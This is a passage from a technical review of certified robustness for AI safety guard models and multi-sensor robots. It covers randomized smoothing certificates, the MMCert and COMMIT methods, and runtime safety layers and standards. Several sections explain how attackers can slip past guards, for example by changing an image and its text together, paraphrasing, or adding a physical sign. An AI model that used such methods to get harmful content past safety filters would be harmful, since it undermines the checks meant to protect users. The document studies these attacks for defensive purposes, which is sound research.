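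4. **Measure what is left.** The boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original picture, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. After the move, the worst guard still flags a share $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\right)$.
5. **Solve for the distance.** This share stays above $\tau$ as long as $r$ is smaller than

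$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

With noise of 1, a threshold of 0.5 and a guard that flags 90% of the copies, the radius $R$ is about 1.28. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the software estimates it from thousands of copies and uses a cautious lower bound. The proof is exact, but the bound holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99% for each picture.

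More noise gives a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct labels at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of photos from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. At a radius of 3.0 the share fell to 12%, and the extra noise cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) point out that no single noise level performs well at both small and large radii.

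### What a very low threshold costs

Delattre and colleagues, who developed a joint certificate for text and images, set the threshold at 0.000046 instead of 0.5. The smoothed guard then classifies an input as unsafe if the guard flags more than 46 in a million noisy copies. The table shows the effect on the image radius when the noise is 1.

| Share of noisy copies flagged | Radius at threshold 0.5 | Radius at threshold 0.000046 |
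|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33 | 6.24 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 5.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.91 |
| 10% | None | 2.63 |
| 1% | None | 1.58 |

The low threshold makes harmful inputs easy to certify, because an attacker has to get almost every noisy copy past the guard, but it also makes false alarms likely. Suppose a guard wrongly flags one in 1,000 noisy copies of a holiday photo. At a threshold of 0.5 the smoothed guard passes the photo, but at 0.000046 it labels it unsafe. With 10,000 copies and 99% confidence, four flagged copies are enough for the photo to be labelled unsafe at the lower threshold.

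The number comes from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, who certified guards for text. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. If a guard flags none of the copies of a prompt, its true rate of flagging them is, with 99% confidence, below

$$1 - 0.01^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.000046.$$

This result applies to each of those prompts separately. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using the same prompts, and they caution that the result is not a general false positive rate.

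Delattre and colleagues applied the threshold to text paired with images, using a different guard, LLaVA-Guard. While building their test set, they checked that image noise alone did not cause "unsafe" verdicts. But they report no false positive rate for harmless pairs, and the 10,000 copies they used per input would be too few to show that a harmless pair stays below the threshold. Even if the guard flagged none of those copies, the true rate at which it flags them could be ten times the threshold.

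They describe the low threshold as conservative, which is fair for an operator who mainly fears missed attacks. But it also makes the owner's harmless holiday photo more likely to be flagged. A guard that flagged everything would have an unlimited radius on every harmful input, so a certified radius means little without a false positive rate.

### Why text is harder

Text has no direct equivalent of normally distributed noise, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which extends image smoothing from classifiers to models that generate text, therefore lists the choice of noise for prompts as an open problem.

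The usual substitute is to replace each token, with probability $\beta$, by a blank mask or by a random token. Masks show the difficulty most simply. If an attacker changes $d$ tokens, a noisy copy of the original matches a noisy copy of the altered text only if the noise happens to mask all $d$ of them, which has probability $\beta^d$. The share of copies that the guard still flags after the attack, $p_{adv}$, therefore has the guaranteed minimum

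$$p_{adv} \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ and a guard that flags 99% of the copies, the minimum is 24% after one changed token, 5% after two, 0.6% after three and zero after four. Even with a perfect guard, the minimum after one changed token would be only 25%, so a threshold of 0.5 would never yield a certificate. This is why the text certificates need such a low threshold. When Chen and colleagues recalculated some of their results with a threshold of 0.1, the average certified number of tokens fell to zero.

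Masking or replacing more tokens would increase the overlap but destroy the request. When Delattre and colleagues randomly replaced a quarter of all tokens and added image noise of 1, the smoothed guard recognised only 33% of the unsafe pairs. When they applied the text noise only to tokens at the end, the guard recognised 91%. Their main results therefore assume that the attacker can change the text only by adding tokens at the end.

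A small certified radius for text is partly appropriate, because a few words can change what a request means. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens someone would have to remove from each of 50 harmful requests to make it harmless. A sensible guarantee should stop one token short of that number, which puts the limit at 2.12 tokens on average. Their certificate for a guard based on GPT-4o reached 2.02, leaving little room for improvement on short requests. The certificates did less well on longer text. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for a Llama-3 guard was at most 6.8.

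### Why separate certificates do not add up

A certificate for either the image or the text assumes that the other input stays the same, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who changes both. Delattre and colleagues give an example showing that such an attack can succeed even when each change is within its certified limit.

Suppose the text noise can produce two forms of a message, $a$ and $b$. Let $\gamma_1$ be how much more common a form is after the attack than before. It is 1 for $a$ and a large number $M$ for $b$. The attacker also moves the picture by $r$, and $z_2$ is a noisy copy's position along that direction, with noise of 1. For a pair made up of a text form $z_1$ and a picture position $z_2$, the combined ratio $\gamma$ satisfies

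$$\log\gamma(z_1, z_2) = \log\gamma_1(z_1) + r z_2 - \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The worst guard flags the pairs with the lowest combined ratio. For form $a$, it flags pictures up to some cut-off position, and for form $b$ that cut-off is lower by $(\log M)/r$. Separate rules for text and image would use the same picture cut-off for both forms, so they can't describe this guard.

An invented example shows that the difference can decide the outcome. The message is one word from a two-word vocabulary, and the noise swaps the word 40% of the time. The guard flags 90% of the noisy pairs, and the threshold is 0.5. The attacker can swap the word, move the picture by 1.25, or do both.

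| What the attacker changes | Lowest share the guard might still flag |
|---|---|
| The word | 85.0% |
| The picture | 51.3% |
| Both | 48.7% |

Each single change has a valid certificate, but making both changes could get the pair past the guard. In the third case, the worst guard flags pairs with the original word up to position 1.61, but pairs with the other word only up to 0.96.

### One threshold for both inputs

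The joint certificate finds this worst guard directly. Let $q(z_1)$ be the probability that the noise turns the original text into $z_1$, and write

$$A(z_1, t) = \frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\left(\log t - \log\gamma_1(z_1)\right).$$

The share of original noisy pairs whose combined ratio is at most $t$ is then

$$F(t) = \sum_{z_1} q(z_1)\,\Phi(A(z_1, t)).$$

The worst guard flags exactly the pairs below some value $t^*$, and that value has to satisfy $F(t^*) = p_A$. Let $q'(z_1)$ be the same probability when the noise starts from the attacker's text. After the attack, the guard still flags a share

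$$V = \sum_{z_1} q'(z_1)\,\Phi\left(A(z_1, t^*) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The certificate holds if $V$ stays above the threshold for every permitted change to the text.

Although the inputs are a sentence and a whole picture, the software only has to search for one number, $t^*$. With text alone, $F$ would rise in jumps and might skip over $p_A$. The image noise smooths out the jumps, so $F$ equals $p_A$ at exactly one value. Delattre and colleagues also prove that $V$ never increases as $r$ grows, so the software only needs to check the largest permitted image change. With random replacement, the result depends on how many tokens the attacker changes but not on which ones, so the software doesn't need to try different wordings. These calculations take less than a second per input.

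### Results on memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on their 400 memes that are harmful only through the combination of image and text. The averages below come from a subset of 100 for which at least one method produced a certificate, so they exclude most of the failures.

| Certificate | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

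The joint certificate is only slightly weaker than the separate ones. However, its two figures don't form a single guarantee, because the radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker adds one token. In a related experiment, the average radius was 3.21 when the attacker added as many tokens as the certificate allowed.

Most of the image radius comes from the low threshold. The averages appear to use noise of 1, for which the threshold contributes 3.91 to any radius. Subtracting that from the average of 3.99 leaves 0.08, so the guard probably flags only slightly more than half of a typical meme's noisy copies. At a threshold of 0.5, many of these memes would have no certificate.

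When the attacker could add three tokens and change the picture by 0.5, the method certified 38% of the memes. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost none, even when the attacker could hardly change the picture. The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages refer to all 400 memes or to the favourable 100.

An attacker who can replace any word is harder to defend against. Under this attack, the joint certificate covered an average of 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for the text-only certificate. One meme reads "Look how many people love you", and its harm depends on the picture beside it. Changing "love" to "hate" can flip the guard's verdict on the text and picture together, so no certificate for this meme can cover even one replaced word.

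The method worked about as well without any adjustment on the 126 interaction-only cases in MM-SafetyBench (7.5% of 1,680 samples), averaging 3.62 added tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

The researchers also attacked 20 examples directly. At the certified limits, the attack raised the average share of noisy copies that the guard judged safe to 74%. (The paper also describes this figure as a share of trials, but that reading doesn't fit its conclusion.) The certificate held because the guard still flagged the other 26%, far more than 0.0046%. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack would usually have succeeded.

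Each certificate took about 500 seconds on a data-centre chip, compared with 156 for images alone, because the guard has to check thousands of noisy copies. At that speed, one chip could process about 170 requests a day. A faster version took 44 seconds, but it lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average number of tokens from 1.48 to 1.23.

An attack just outside a certificate's limit may still fail, because the calculation assumes the worst guard consistent with $p_A$, and a real guard is probably better than that. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent gap between the robustness that certificates guarantee and the robustness measured with attacks.

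### MMCert: dropping parts of each input

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a small random selection of elements from each input and discards the rest, instead of adding noise. The method suits any input that software can divide into elements, such as pixels, video frames or audio frames. The model answers for many such selections, and the method returns the most frequent answer. The attacker may add, delete or alter a limited number of elements in each input, with no limit on how much each one changes.

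In one experiment, a model had to recognise emotions from video clips with sound. Each selection kept 5 of 108 image frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker alters eight image frames and eight audio frames, about 61% of the selections contain no altered frame. In the worst case, the other 39% all switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the leading answer must be at least 78 percentage points ahead before the attack.

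MMCert guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of clips under this attack. An older method that draws its selection from all the frames pooled together guaranteed none. When the attacker could rewrite ten frames of each kind, MMCert also guaranteed none, partly because the researchers used only 100 selections per clip. The leading answer would have needed a lead of 93 percentage points, but even if all 100 selections had agreed, the researchers could have concluded only that its true share was at least about 91% at their confidence level. More selections would help slightly, but with these settings the guarantee could not extend beyond 11 frames of each kind, however many selections were used.

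The limits also cover very different shares of the two inputs. Eight of 108 image frames are 7% of the video, while eight audio frames are one ten-thousandth of the recording and much shorter than a spoken word. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping fewer elements from whichever input the attacker can alter more.

MMCert works when the evidence is spread over many frames, as a smile usually is, but interaction-only harm may depend on a few words and one detail of a picture. If the harm needs two particular words and two particular parts of the picture, and MMCert keeps a random half of the words and of the picture, all four remain only about 6% of the time.

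Delattre and colleagues tried this kind of selection on about 100 of their memes. When they kept half of each input, LLaVA-Guard flagged an average of 12% of the selections, and none of the memes qualified for a certificate. Keeping the whole picture and 20% of the text didn't help. An average of 12% is far above 0.000046, so the researchers must have held MMCert to a stricter threshold than their own method, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But a lower threshold would probably not have let many memes qualify. When the method keeps half the words, an attacker who alters one word affects half the selections, so the guard would have to flag more than half of them before the attack.

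### A new sign, a paraphrase and a different video

Both methods are designed for an attacker who makes a small change to an existing input, but many of the attacks on robots and agents are not small changes in this sense.

A sign that covers 50 by 50 pixels of a camera image affects 7,500 colour values. Changing each value by half its full range produces a change of size about 43, more than ten times the average radius of 3.76. MMCert suits this case better because it counts altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. But in its experiment on finding the road in camera and depth images, it kept 9,000 of 465,750 colour pixels. With that setting, it can't certify anything once an attacker alters more than about 35 colour pixels, which is less than a 6-by-6 square.

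All of these text limits count changed tokens, so they exclude a paraphrase that replaces nearly every token of a request but keeps its meaning, even though the verdict should stay the same. They also allow the addition of "not", which changes one token but can reverse a sentence's meaning, in which case the verdict should change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that future certificates may need to measure distance by meaning.

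Video has the same problem. If an attacker reverses the order in which a cook handles raw chicken and salad, nearly every frame position changes, although no new picture appears. For a completely different video, there is no meaningful distance to measure from the original. A certificate covers only alterations to an input that the guard has already caught, so it doesn't cover a newly filmed harmful scene. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, describes the same limit for text: when an attack is not a small local change, the certificate doesn't apply, and the protection is only as good as the underlying model.

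Even for small changes, the choice of measure matters. Cullen and colleagues show how to convert a guarantee from one measure to another, and the converted guarantee is often much smaller. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 3.76 covers a change of only about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels if the attacker may alter every value. Rotating or shifting the picture usually falls outside such limits, though COMMIT, a certificate for systems with several sensors, targets these geometric changes.

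Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate can't show whether an input has already been attacked. An altered picture that fools a guard can have a certificate too, which then guarantees that the wrong verdict is stable. If the attacker is limited to changes within the certified radius, the certificate rules out that the alteration caused the verdict. But an operator who receives a picture from a stranger can't know whether that limit holds.

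### The case for certifying anyway

One reply to these objections is that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues answer that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other safeguards, which they call "security theater". The risk is real, but it comes from how people present certificates. Developers could reduce it by publishing the limit, the threshold and the false positive rate with every result.

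A better reason is that certificates are most effective against the attacks that other defences are least able to stop. A sign or a paraphrase still expresses its harmful meaning in words, so a filter that reads the content may catch it. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels leave no trace in a written description of the picture. An image certificate covers all such changes up to its radius, including those that no one has tried.

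Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable information an operator can act on at present. For example, a moderation service could send uncertified inputs to a human reviewer. Cullen and colleagues also advise restricting access to certification results, because an attacker can use a certificate to rule out places to search.

Developers could also certify one component instead of the whole system. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) proves a minimum similarity between an encoder's vectors for an original image and for any version altered within the limit. Other components that use the encoder can build on that guarantee. Jain and colleagues consider certificates better suited to single perception components, and say that certifying fusion, text generation and instruction following together remains challenging. A guarantee for the encoder alone wouldn't help with interaction-only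 harm, because that error can arise after encoding.

These guarantees apply only to the smoothed version of a model, so an operator who certifies a smoothed guard but deploys the ordinary one for speed has no guarantee. With a threshold of 0.5, a few hundred noisy copies would often be enough for a verdict. With a threshold of 0.000046, showing that a single harmless request falls below it takes about 100,000 copies with no flags, or roughly 26 minutes at the speed of the image-only certificate. A practical joint certificate therefore needs a much higher threshold, which the text part can't yet support. Future papers could show progress by first fixing the false positive rate on harmless pairs, at 1% for example, and then reporting how large a change they can certify.

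## Guarantees for whole machines with many sensors

A certificate for a guard model covers one decision about one request. A car or a household robot combines several sensors and makes many decisions a second, so a guarantee for the whole machine has to cover all its sensors and every step of a movement.

Carmakers disagree about how many sensors a machine needs. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types of sensor (Weißenberg, *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, 2026). Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, a fool's errand (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*, 2026). Waymo's chief executive believes cameras alone can't support full autonomy.

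### The arithmetic of three sensors

The case for more sensors rests on the premise that they fail in different ways. Fog, for example, obscures a camera's view but hardly affects radar. *ADM-Fusion* (Moughnieh, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2026) starts from this premise and adjusts each sensor's weight as conditions change. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) notes that it is also harder for an attacker to fool every sensor consistently than to fool one.

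More sensors may not make a machine safer, because each one gives an attacker another way in. A learned fusion step may also rely mostly on one sensor, in which case the others add little protection.

If an attacker fools each of a car's three sensors independently with probability 0.1, the attack's chance of success depends on how many sensors must be fooled. If one is enough, the probability is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%, which is worse than the 10% for a car with a single sensor. If two are needed, it is $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$, or 2.8%. If all three are needed, it is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%.

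How many sensors an attacker must fool depends partly on the attacker's goal. If the car brakes whenever any of its three sensors reports an obstacle, the attacker must fool all three to hide a pedestrian but only one to make the car brake unnecessarily. If the car brakes only when all three agree, these numbers are reversed. Under majority voting, either attack requires fooling two sensors and has a 2.8% chance of success.

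These figures change if a single cause can fool all three sensors at once. The table keeps each sensor's own rate at 10% and varies how often a shared cause occurs.

| Sensors the attacker must fool | No shared cause | Shared cause in 2% of attempts | Shared cause in 5% of attempts | Sensors always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 24.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
| Two | 2.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 10% |
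| All three | 0.1% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

If a shared cause defeats all three sensors in just 2% of attempts, the attack on all three is about twenty times as likely to succeed. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one experiment in which a single printed object fooled camera and lidar together, and another in which one object fooled camera, lidar and radar.

Gaps in training data could have the same effect without an attacker. If one model interprets the input from all the sensors, a scene unlike anything in its training data may confuse the model whichever sensor detects it. Weißenberg reports that neither Tesla's cars nor those with many sensors reliably recognise unusual situations.

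### Disturbing one sensor out of two

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (*Fusion is Not Enough*, 2023) tested six models that detect objects by fusing camera and lidar data. They disturbed only the camera images and left the lidar data correct. Lidar is usually the more informative sensor for this task, so the models had a good chance of still detecting objects correctly.

When the disturbance was in the background, such as on the road, two of the models got much worse at detecting everything nearby. Their average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four models' scores changed by less than 2%. When the disturbance was on a particular object, all six models were affected, and their average confidence that the object was there fell by 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156. The drop was 90% for a model that used only cameras, so correct lidar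 data gave only a little protection.

When an attack targets a single object, these models therefore behave much as if fooling one sensor were enough. In a physical test with a similar result, average confidence in three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. But the test combined the researchers' own photos with lidar data from an existing recording, so it did not test a complete car.

Newer results suggest that camera-radar fusion has a similar weakness. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five fusion models. Strong motion blur in the images lowered the average precision of CRN, which detects objects, by 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by only 3%. For Cam&mmWave, which estimates distances, the blur made the average error five times as large, while the missing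 radar points raised it by 3%.

The detection models are comparatively robust to radar attacks, as Zhou and colleagues say, but this isn't reassuring. A model that barely changes when it loses most of its radar data can't be using radar much, so radar is unlikely to compensate when the camera fails. Losing 70% of the radar points can't be directly compared with any amount of camera blur, however. Zhou and colleagues recommend that future systems estimate how reliable each sensor is at any moment, check whether the sensors agree, and fall back on the others when one degrades.

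Few researchers have studied attacks on perception systems that fuse data from several sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that only seven examined fused systems and only 15 included real-world tests. They also found that researchers who expose a weakness in one sensor often recommend fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack.

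### COMMIT: a certificate for camera and lidar together

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented in *COMMIT* what they describe as the first robustness certificate for systems that fuse several sensors. It covers cases where the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees in either direction or is anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. Such movements alter a large part of the image and many laser points at once, which is far more change than an ordinary certificate based on randomized smoothing can cover.

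COMMIT can guarantee that the system reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8. It can also guarantee that the system locates the car well enough, meaning that the predicted three-dimensional box and the true box have an overlap of at least 0.5 (their shared volume divided by their combined volume).

For rotations, the guarantee of detection takes four steps.

1. **Divide the range.** The software splits the 60 degrees into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees. For each one, a driving simulator supplies the camera image and the lidar points.
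2. **Add noise.** The model processes 1,000 noisy copies of each pair. The noise has strength $\sigma_x$ for the image and $\sigma_p$ for the lidar points, so engineers can set the two separately. The smoothed system reports the median confidence over the copies.
3. **Allow for positions in between.** The car may stand at an angle that the simulator didn't produce. Let $M_x$ be the furthest that any image in the range can be from the nearest simulated one, and $M_p$ the same for the lidar points. To allow for this gap, the certificate replaces the median with a lower percentile,

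$$\underline{q} = \Phi(-D), \qquad \text{where} \qquad D^2 = (M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2.$$

4. **Take the worst case.** The lowest of these percentile values across all the intervals is the guaranteed minimum confidence.

If the gap is 0.6 times the noise for the image and 0.8 times the noise for the lidar points, the combined gap $D$ is 1 and the percentile is about 16. The certificate then holds if, at every simulated angle, about 84% or more of the noisy copies give a confidence above 0.8. Because the formula combines both gaps, the guarantee holds when the image and the lidar points change together.

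To guarantee the location, the software finds upper and lower limits for the seven numbers that describe a box: three for position, three for size and one for rotation. It then calculates the smallest overlap that any box within those limits could have with the true box.

The third step assumes, without proof, that within a very small interval no two positions differ more than the two ends do. Huang and colleagues found no exceptions in random samples, but they say the assumption is hard to prove. The guarantee also has a statistical confidence of 95%.

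They tested four models on 62 simulated scenes for each type of movement. The table gives the share of scenes with a guarantee over the full range.

| Model | Sensors | Rotation, detected | Rotation, located | Shift, detected | Shift, located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

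The design of the fusion step seems to matter at least as much as the number of sensors. CLOCs is the only model with guarantees in all four columns, which supports fusion. But FocalsConv also uses both sensors and has no guarantee for shifts, possibly because it depends heavily on the image. Under rotation, the camera-only model has guaranteed detection in more scenes than CLOCs.

The zeros for the lidar model are partly due to the strict confidence limit. Lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the share of scenes with guaranteed detection under rotation from 0% to 63%.

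Smoothing can also make a model worse. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, the ordinary version of CLOCs detected the car at every angle tested in all scenes, but the smoothed version did so in only half. At 30 degrees, the smoothed version did better: it still succeeded in 50% of scenes, compared with 3% for the ordinary version.

Huang and colleagues call these movements "semantic attacks", but the certificate covers only awkward positions of a normal car. It doesn't cover a pattern stuck on the car or false laser signals, which would change one sensor's data without a matching change in the other's. All the scenes came from one simulated town, with images of only 64 by 87 pixels, so the certificate may not hold for real sensor data.

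Certificates for several inputs have developed since then, but not to handle moving objects. Delattre and colleagues' 2026 joint certificate covers only text and images. Li and colleagues' April 2026 survey of robot models still lists certified robustness over a whole trajectory as an open problem.

### Why a movement needs more than a series of certificates

A certificate might guarantee that no permitted disturbance of the camera image can shift a robot arm's next position by more than 1 millimetre. But an attacker can disturb every image, and each error changes where the next movement starts, so the errors can add up to more than 1 millimetre.

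Let $e_t$ be the arm's distance from its intended path after $t$ decisions, $\varepsilon$ the largest new error per decision, and $L$ the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks between decisions. Then

$$e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_T \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

when the arm starts on its path and $L$ is not 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 millimetre, the limit after 100 decisions is about 10 millimetres if the arm corrects a tenth of its error each time ($L = 0.9$). If errors neither grow nor shrink, it is 100 millimetres. If they grow by 5% each time, it is 2.6 metres, and the guarantee is useless in a kitchen.

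Engineers can calculate $L$ for a simple machine on a known path, but usually not for a learned model that handles objects, because a small error can change the outcome abruptly when the machine touches something. For example, an arm may grip a cup if it is one millimetre off but knock it over if it is two millimetres off.

The robot's errors also change what its camera sees next. After the robot drifts a few centimetres, the image may differ from the expected one by far more than the certificate covers. Engineers can't certify every view in advance, because they don't know which views the robot's errors will produce.

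Certifying each new view as it arrives would take too long. A driving system has to finish its checks in under a tenth of a second, the time a car at 20 metres per second takes to travel 2 metres. Delattre and colleagues needed 500 seconds for each certificate, in which time the same car would travel 10 kilometres. Li and colleagues point out that even a correct decision can be useless if a safety check delays it.

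COMMIT avoids this limit because engineers run it before the car is on the road. It needs 600,000 model runs for each rotation scene, which is acceptable in a laboratory. But the results apply only to the scenes the engineers simulated.

### Safety layers that work while the machine runs

A runtime safety layer is a separate, simpler program that checks a learned model's commands and changes or blocks the dangerous ones. Because the layer doesn't need to predict what the model will do, engineers can prove properties of the machine without analysing the model's billions of parameters.

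One such layer uses a control barrier function, written $h(x)$, which is positive when the machine's state $x$ is safe and zero at the limit. For a kitchen robot that must keep its arm 20 centimetres from people, $h$ is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.2 metres. The layer replaces the model's command $u_{model}$ with the nearest command $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

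where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the layer is. With $\alpha$ at 2 per second, the arm may approach a person at up to 1 metre per second from 70 centimetres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 30 centimetres away. If the arm starts outside the limit, $h$ never reaches zero, whatever the learned model commands.

The proof assumes that the distance measurement is correct, that the motors carry out their commands, that the layer updates quickly enough, and that people move no faster than some limit. Even if all of this holds, a person can still walk into an arm that has stopped.

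A reachability check works out everywhere the machine and the people around it could be over the next few seconds. It permits a movement only if the machine can still stop safely afterwards. For a car that detects an obstacle 40 metres ahead and takes a tenth of a second to react, the highest permitted speed $v$ satisfies

$$0.1v + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 40.$$

With dry-road braking of $b = 6$ metres per second squared, the car may travel at about 21 metres per second (77 km/h). If the check has to allow for ice, with $b = 2$, the limit falls to about 12 metres per second (45 km/h). Always allowing for ice would make the car safer but frustratingly slow, while estimating the state of the road would make the check depend on perception again.

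The simplest layer is an emergency stop, which cuts power to the motors either immediately or after bringing the machine to a controlled halt. Engineers can measure how long this takes and build the circuit so that the learned model can't affect it. However, stopping isn't always safe, because a humanoid robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby.

None of these layers can guarantee that the perception model identifies an object correctly. If the model mistakes a knife for a spoon, the barrier function enforces the rule for spoons, and the arm can bring the blade to someone's hand without violating any limit. The mathematics is still correct, but it relies on a false description of the scene. Engineers could apply the knife rule to every object, but that would prevent the robot from handing people harmless objects such as cups.

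With a safety layer, the risk of harm therefore depends mainly on how often the machine's description of the scene is wrong. If the layer fails once in 10 million movements but the perception model misses a dangerous object once in 10,000, improving the layer would make almost no difference to that risk.

If the layer uses the same camera as the learned model, one printed pattern could mislead both. A separate laser scanner that only measures distance is a better choice for keeping people away from the arm. It can't recognise a knife either, but it is less likely to fail at the same time as the camera.

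### What certification means to a regulator

In this field, a certificate is a mathematical proof. Regulators usually use "certification" to mean that a manufacturer or an outside body has checked a product's design, tests and documents against a list of requirements, so a robot certified in this sense may have no proof of robustness.

The table shows the main standards and laws as they stood at the end of 2025. Drafts and deadlines may have changed since then.

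| Standard or law | What it covers | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Robots that share a workspace with people | Published in 2016, with its main content now in ISO 10218 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively, including humanoids | In drafting, not published |
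| ISO 26262 | Faults in a road vehicle's electronics | Second edition published in 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle hazards that arise without any fault | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU, including robots | Adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027 |
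| EU AI Act | AI systems, with stricter duties for high-risk ones | In force since 2024, with duties for AI in regulated products due in August 2027 |

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that last date, to August 2028 at the latest.

ISO/TS 15066 is the most concrete of these documents. It limits the force and pressure that a robot may exert on different parts of the body, and gives a method for calculating how far the robot must stay from people. For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is approaching at 1 metre per second. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate, stopping 0.3 seconds later, the person covers 64 centimetres in that time and the robot covers 25. They must therefore be at least 89 centimetres apart when the robot detects the person, plus a margin for measurement errors.

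A learned model can control such a robot without much difficulty, because a scanner and a speed limit outside the model enforce the safe distance. This fits the standards well, but it prevents only injuries from contact, not fires or other harm. ISO 10218 also doesn't cover household robots, which come under ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots that predates vision-language-action models.

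Humanoids don't fit the older standards, which generally treat a machine without power as safe, because a robot that balances can fall when it loses power. A standard for these robots has to define a safe way to stop, such as kneeling or sitting down first, and what the robot should do if it has no time for that.

### Where learned models fit badly

Traditional safety engineering begins with a requirement, such as "stop when a person is within 89 centimetres", and traces it to the part of the program that fulfils it, which an inspector can read. A learned model has no identifiable line of code that makes it stop for a child, so the inspector has to rely on tests.

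Tests alone rarely provide enough evidence for a safety guarantee. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required safety functions to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show the same for a learned model with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would take about four months to accumulate those hours. The count would have to start again after any update to the model, because the update could change its behaviour.

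Learned models can also do harm when nothing is broken. A camera and a model that both work as designed can still miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip or a software bug, while ISO 21448 covers cases like this one. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers are asked to search for the conditions that trigger such failures, but they cannot prove that they have found them all.

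The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", but it isn't obvious whether this includes a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The answer also affects how the AI Act applies, because the Act treats the AI in a machine as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machinery rules require an outside assessment. If a scanner carries out all the official safety functions, the model that decides what to do with the chopping board may fall outside the strictest rules.

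The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't set a number. A result like COMMIT's could count as evidence, though the Act doesn't require one. Cars have their own approval system, and the Act's detailed requirements don't apply to them directly.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around safety cases.

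For the kitchen robot, the main claim might be that it won't seriously injure anyone in an ordinary home. One supporting claim could be that the arm never hits a person hard, with force measurements as evidence. Another could be that the robot doesn't put flammable objects on a hot ring, with evidence from tests of the learned model and from a separate temperature sensor that blocks the movement. A safety case can therefore include a learned model that no inspector can read, as long as the argument doesn't depend on the model alone.

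A safety case also shows what a certificate does not prove. A certificate from COMMIT could support the claim that a car detects the vehicle ahead at any angle up to 30 degrees. But the safety case would still need evidence that the simulated images resemble real ones, that the car runs the smoothed version of the model, and that 30 degrees is enough.

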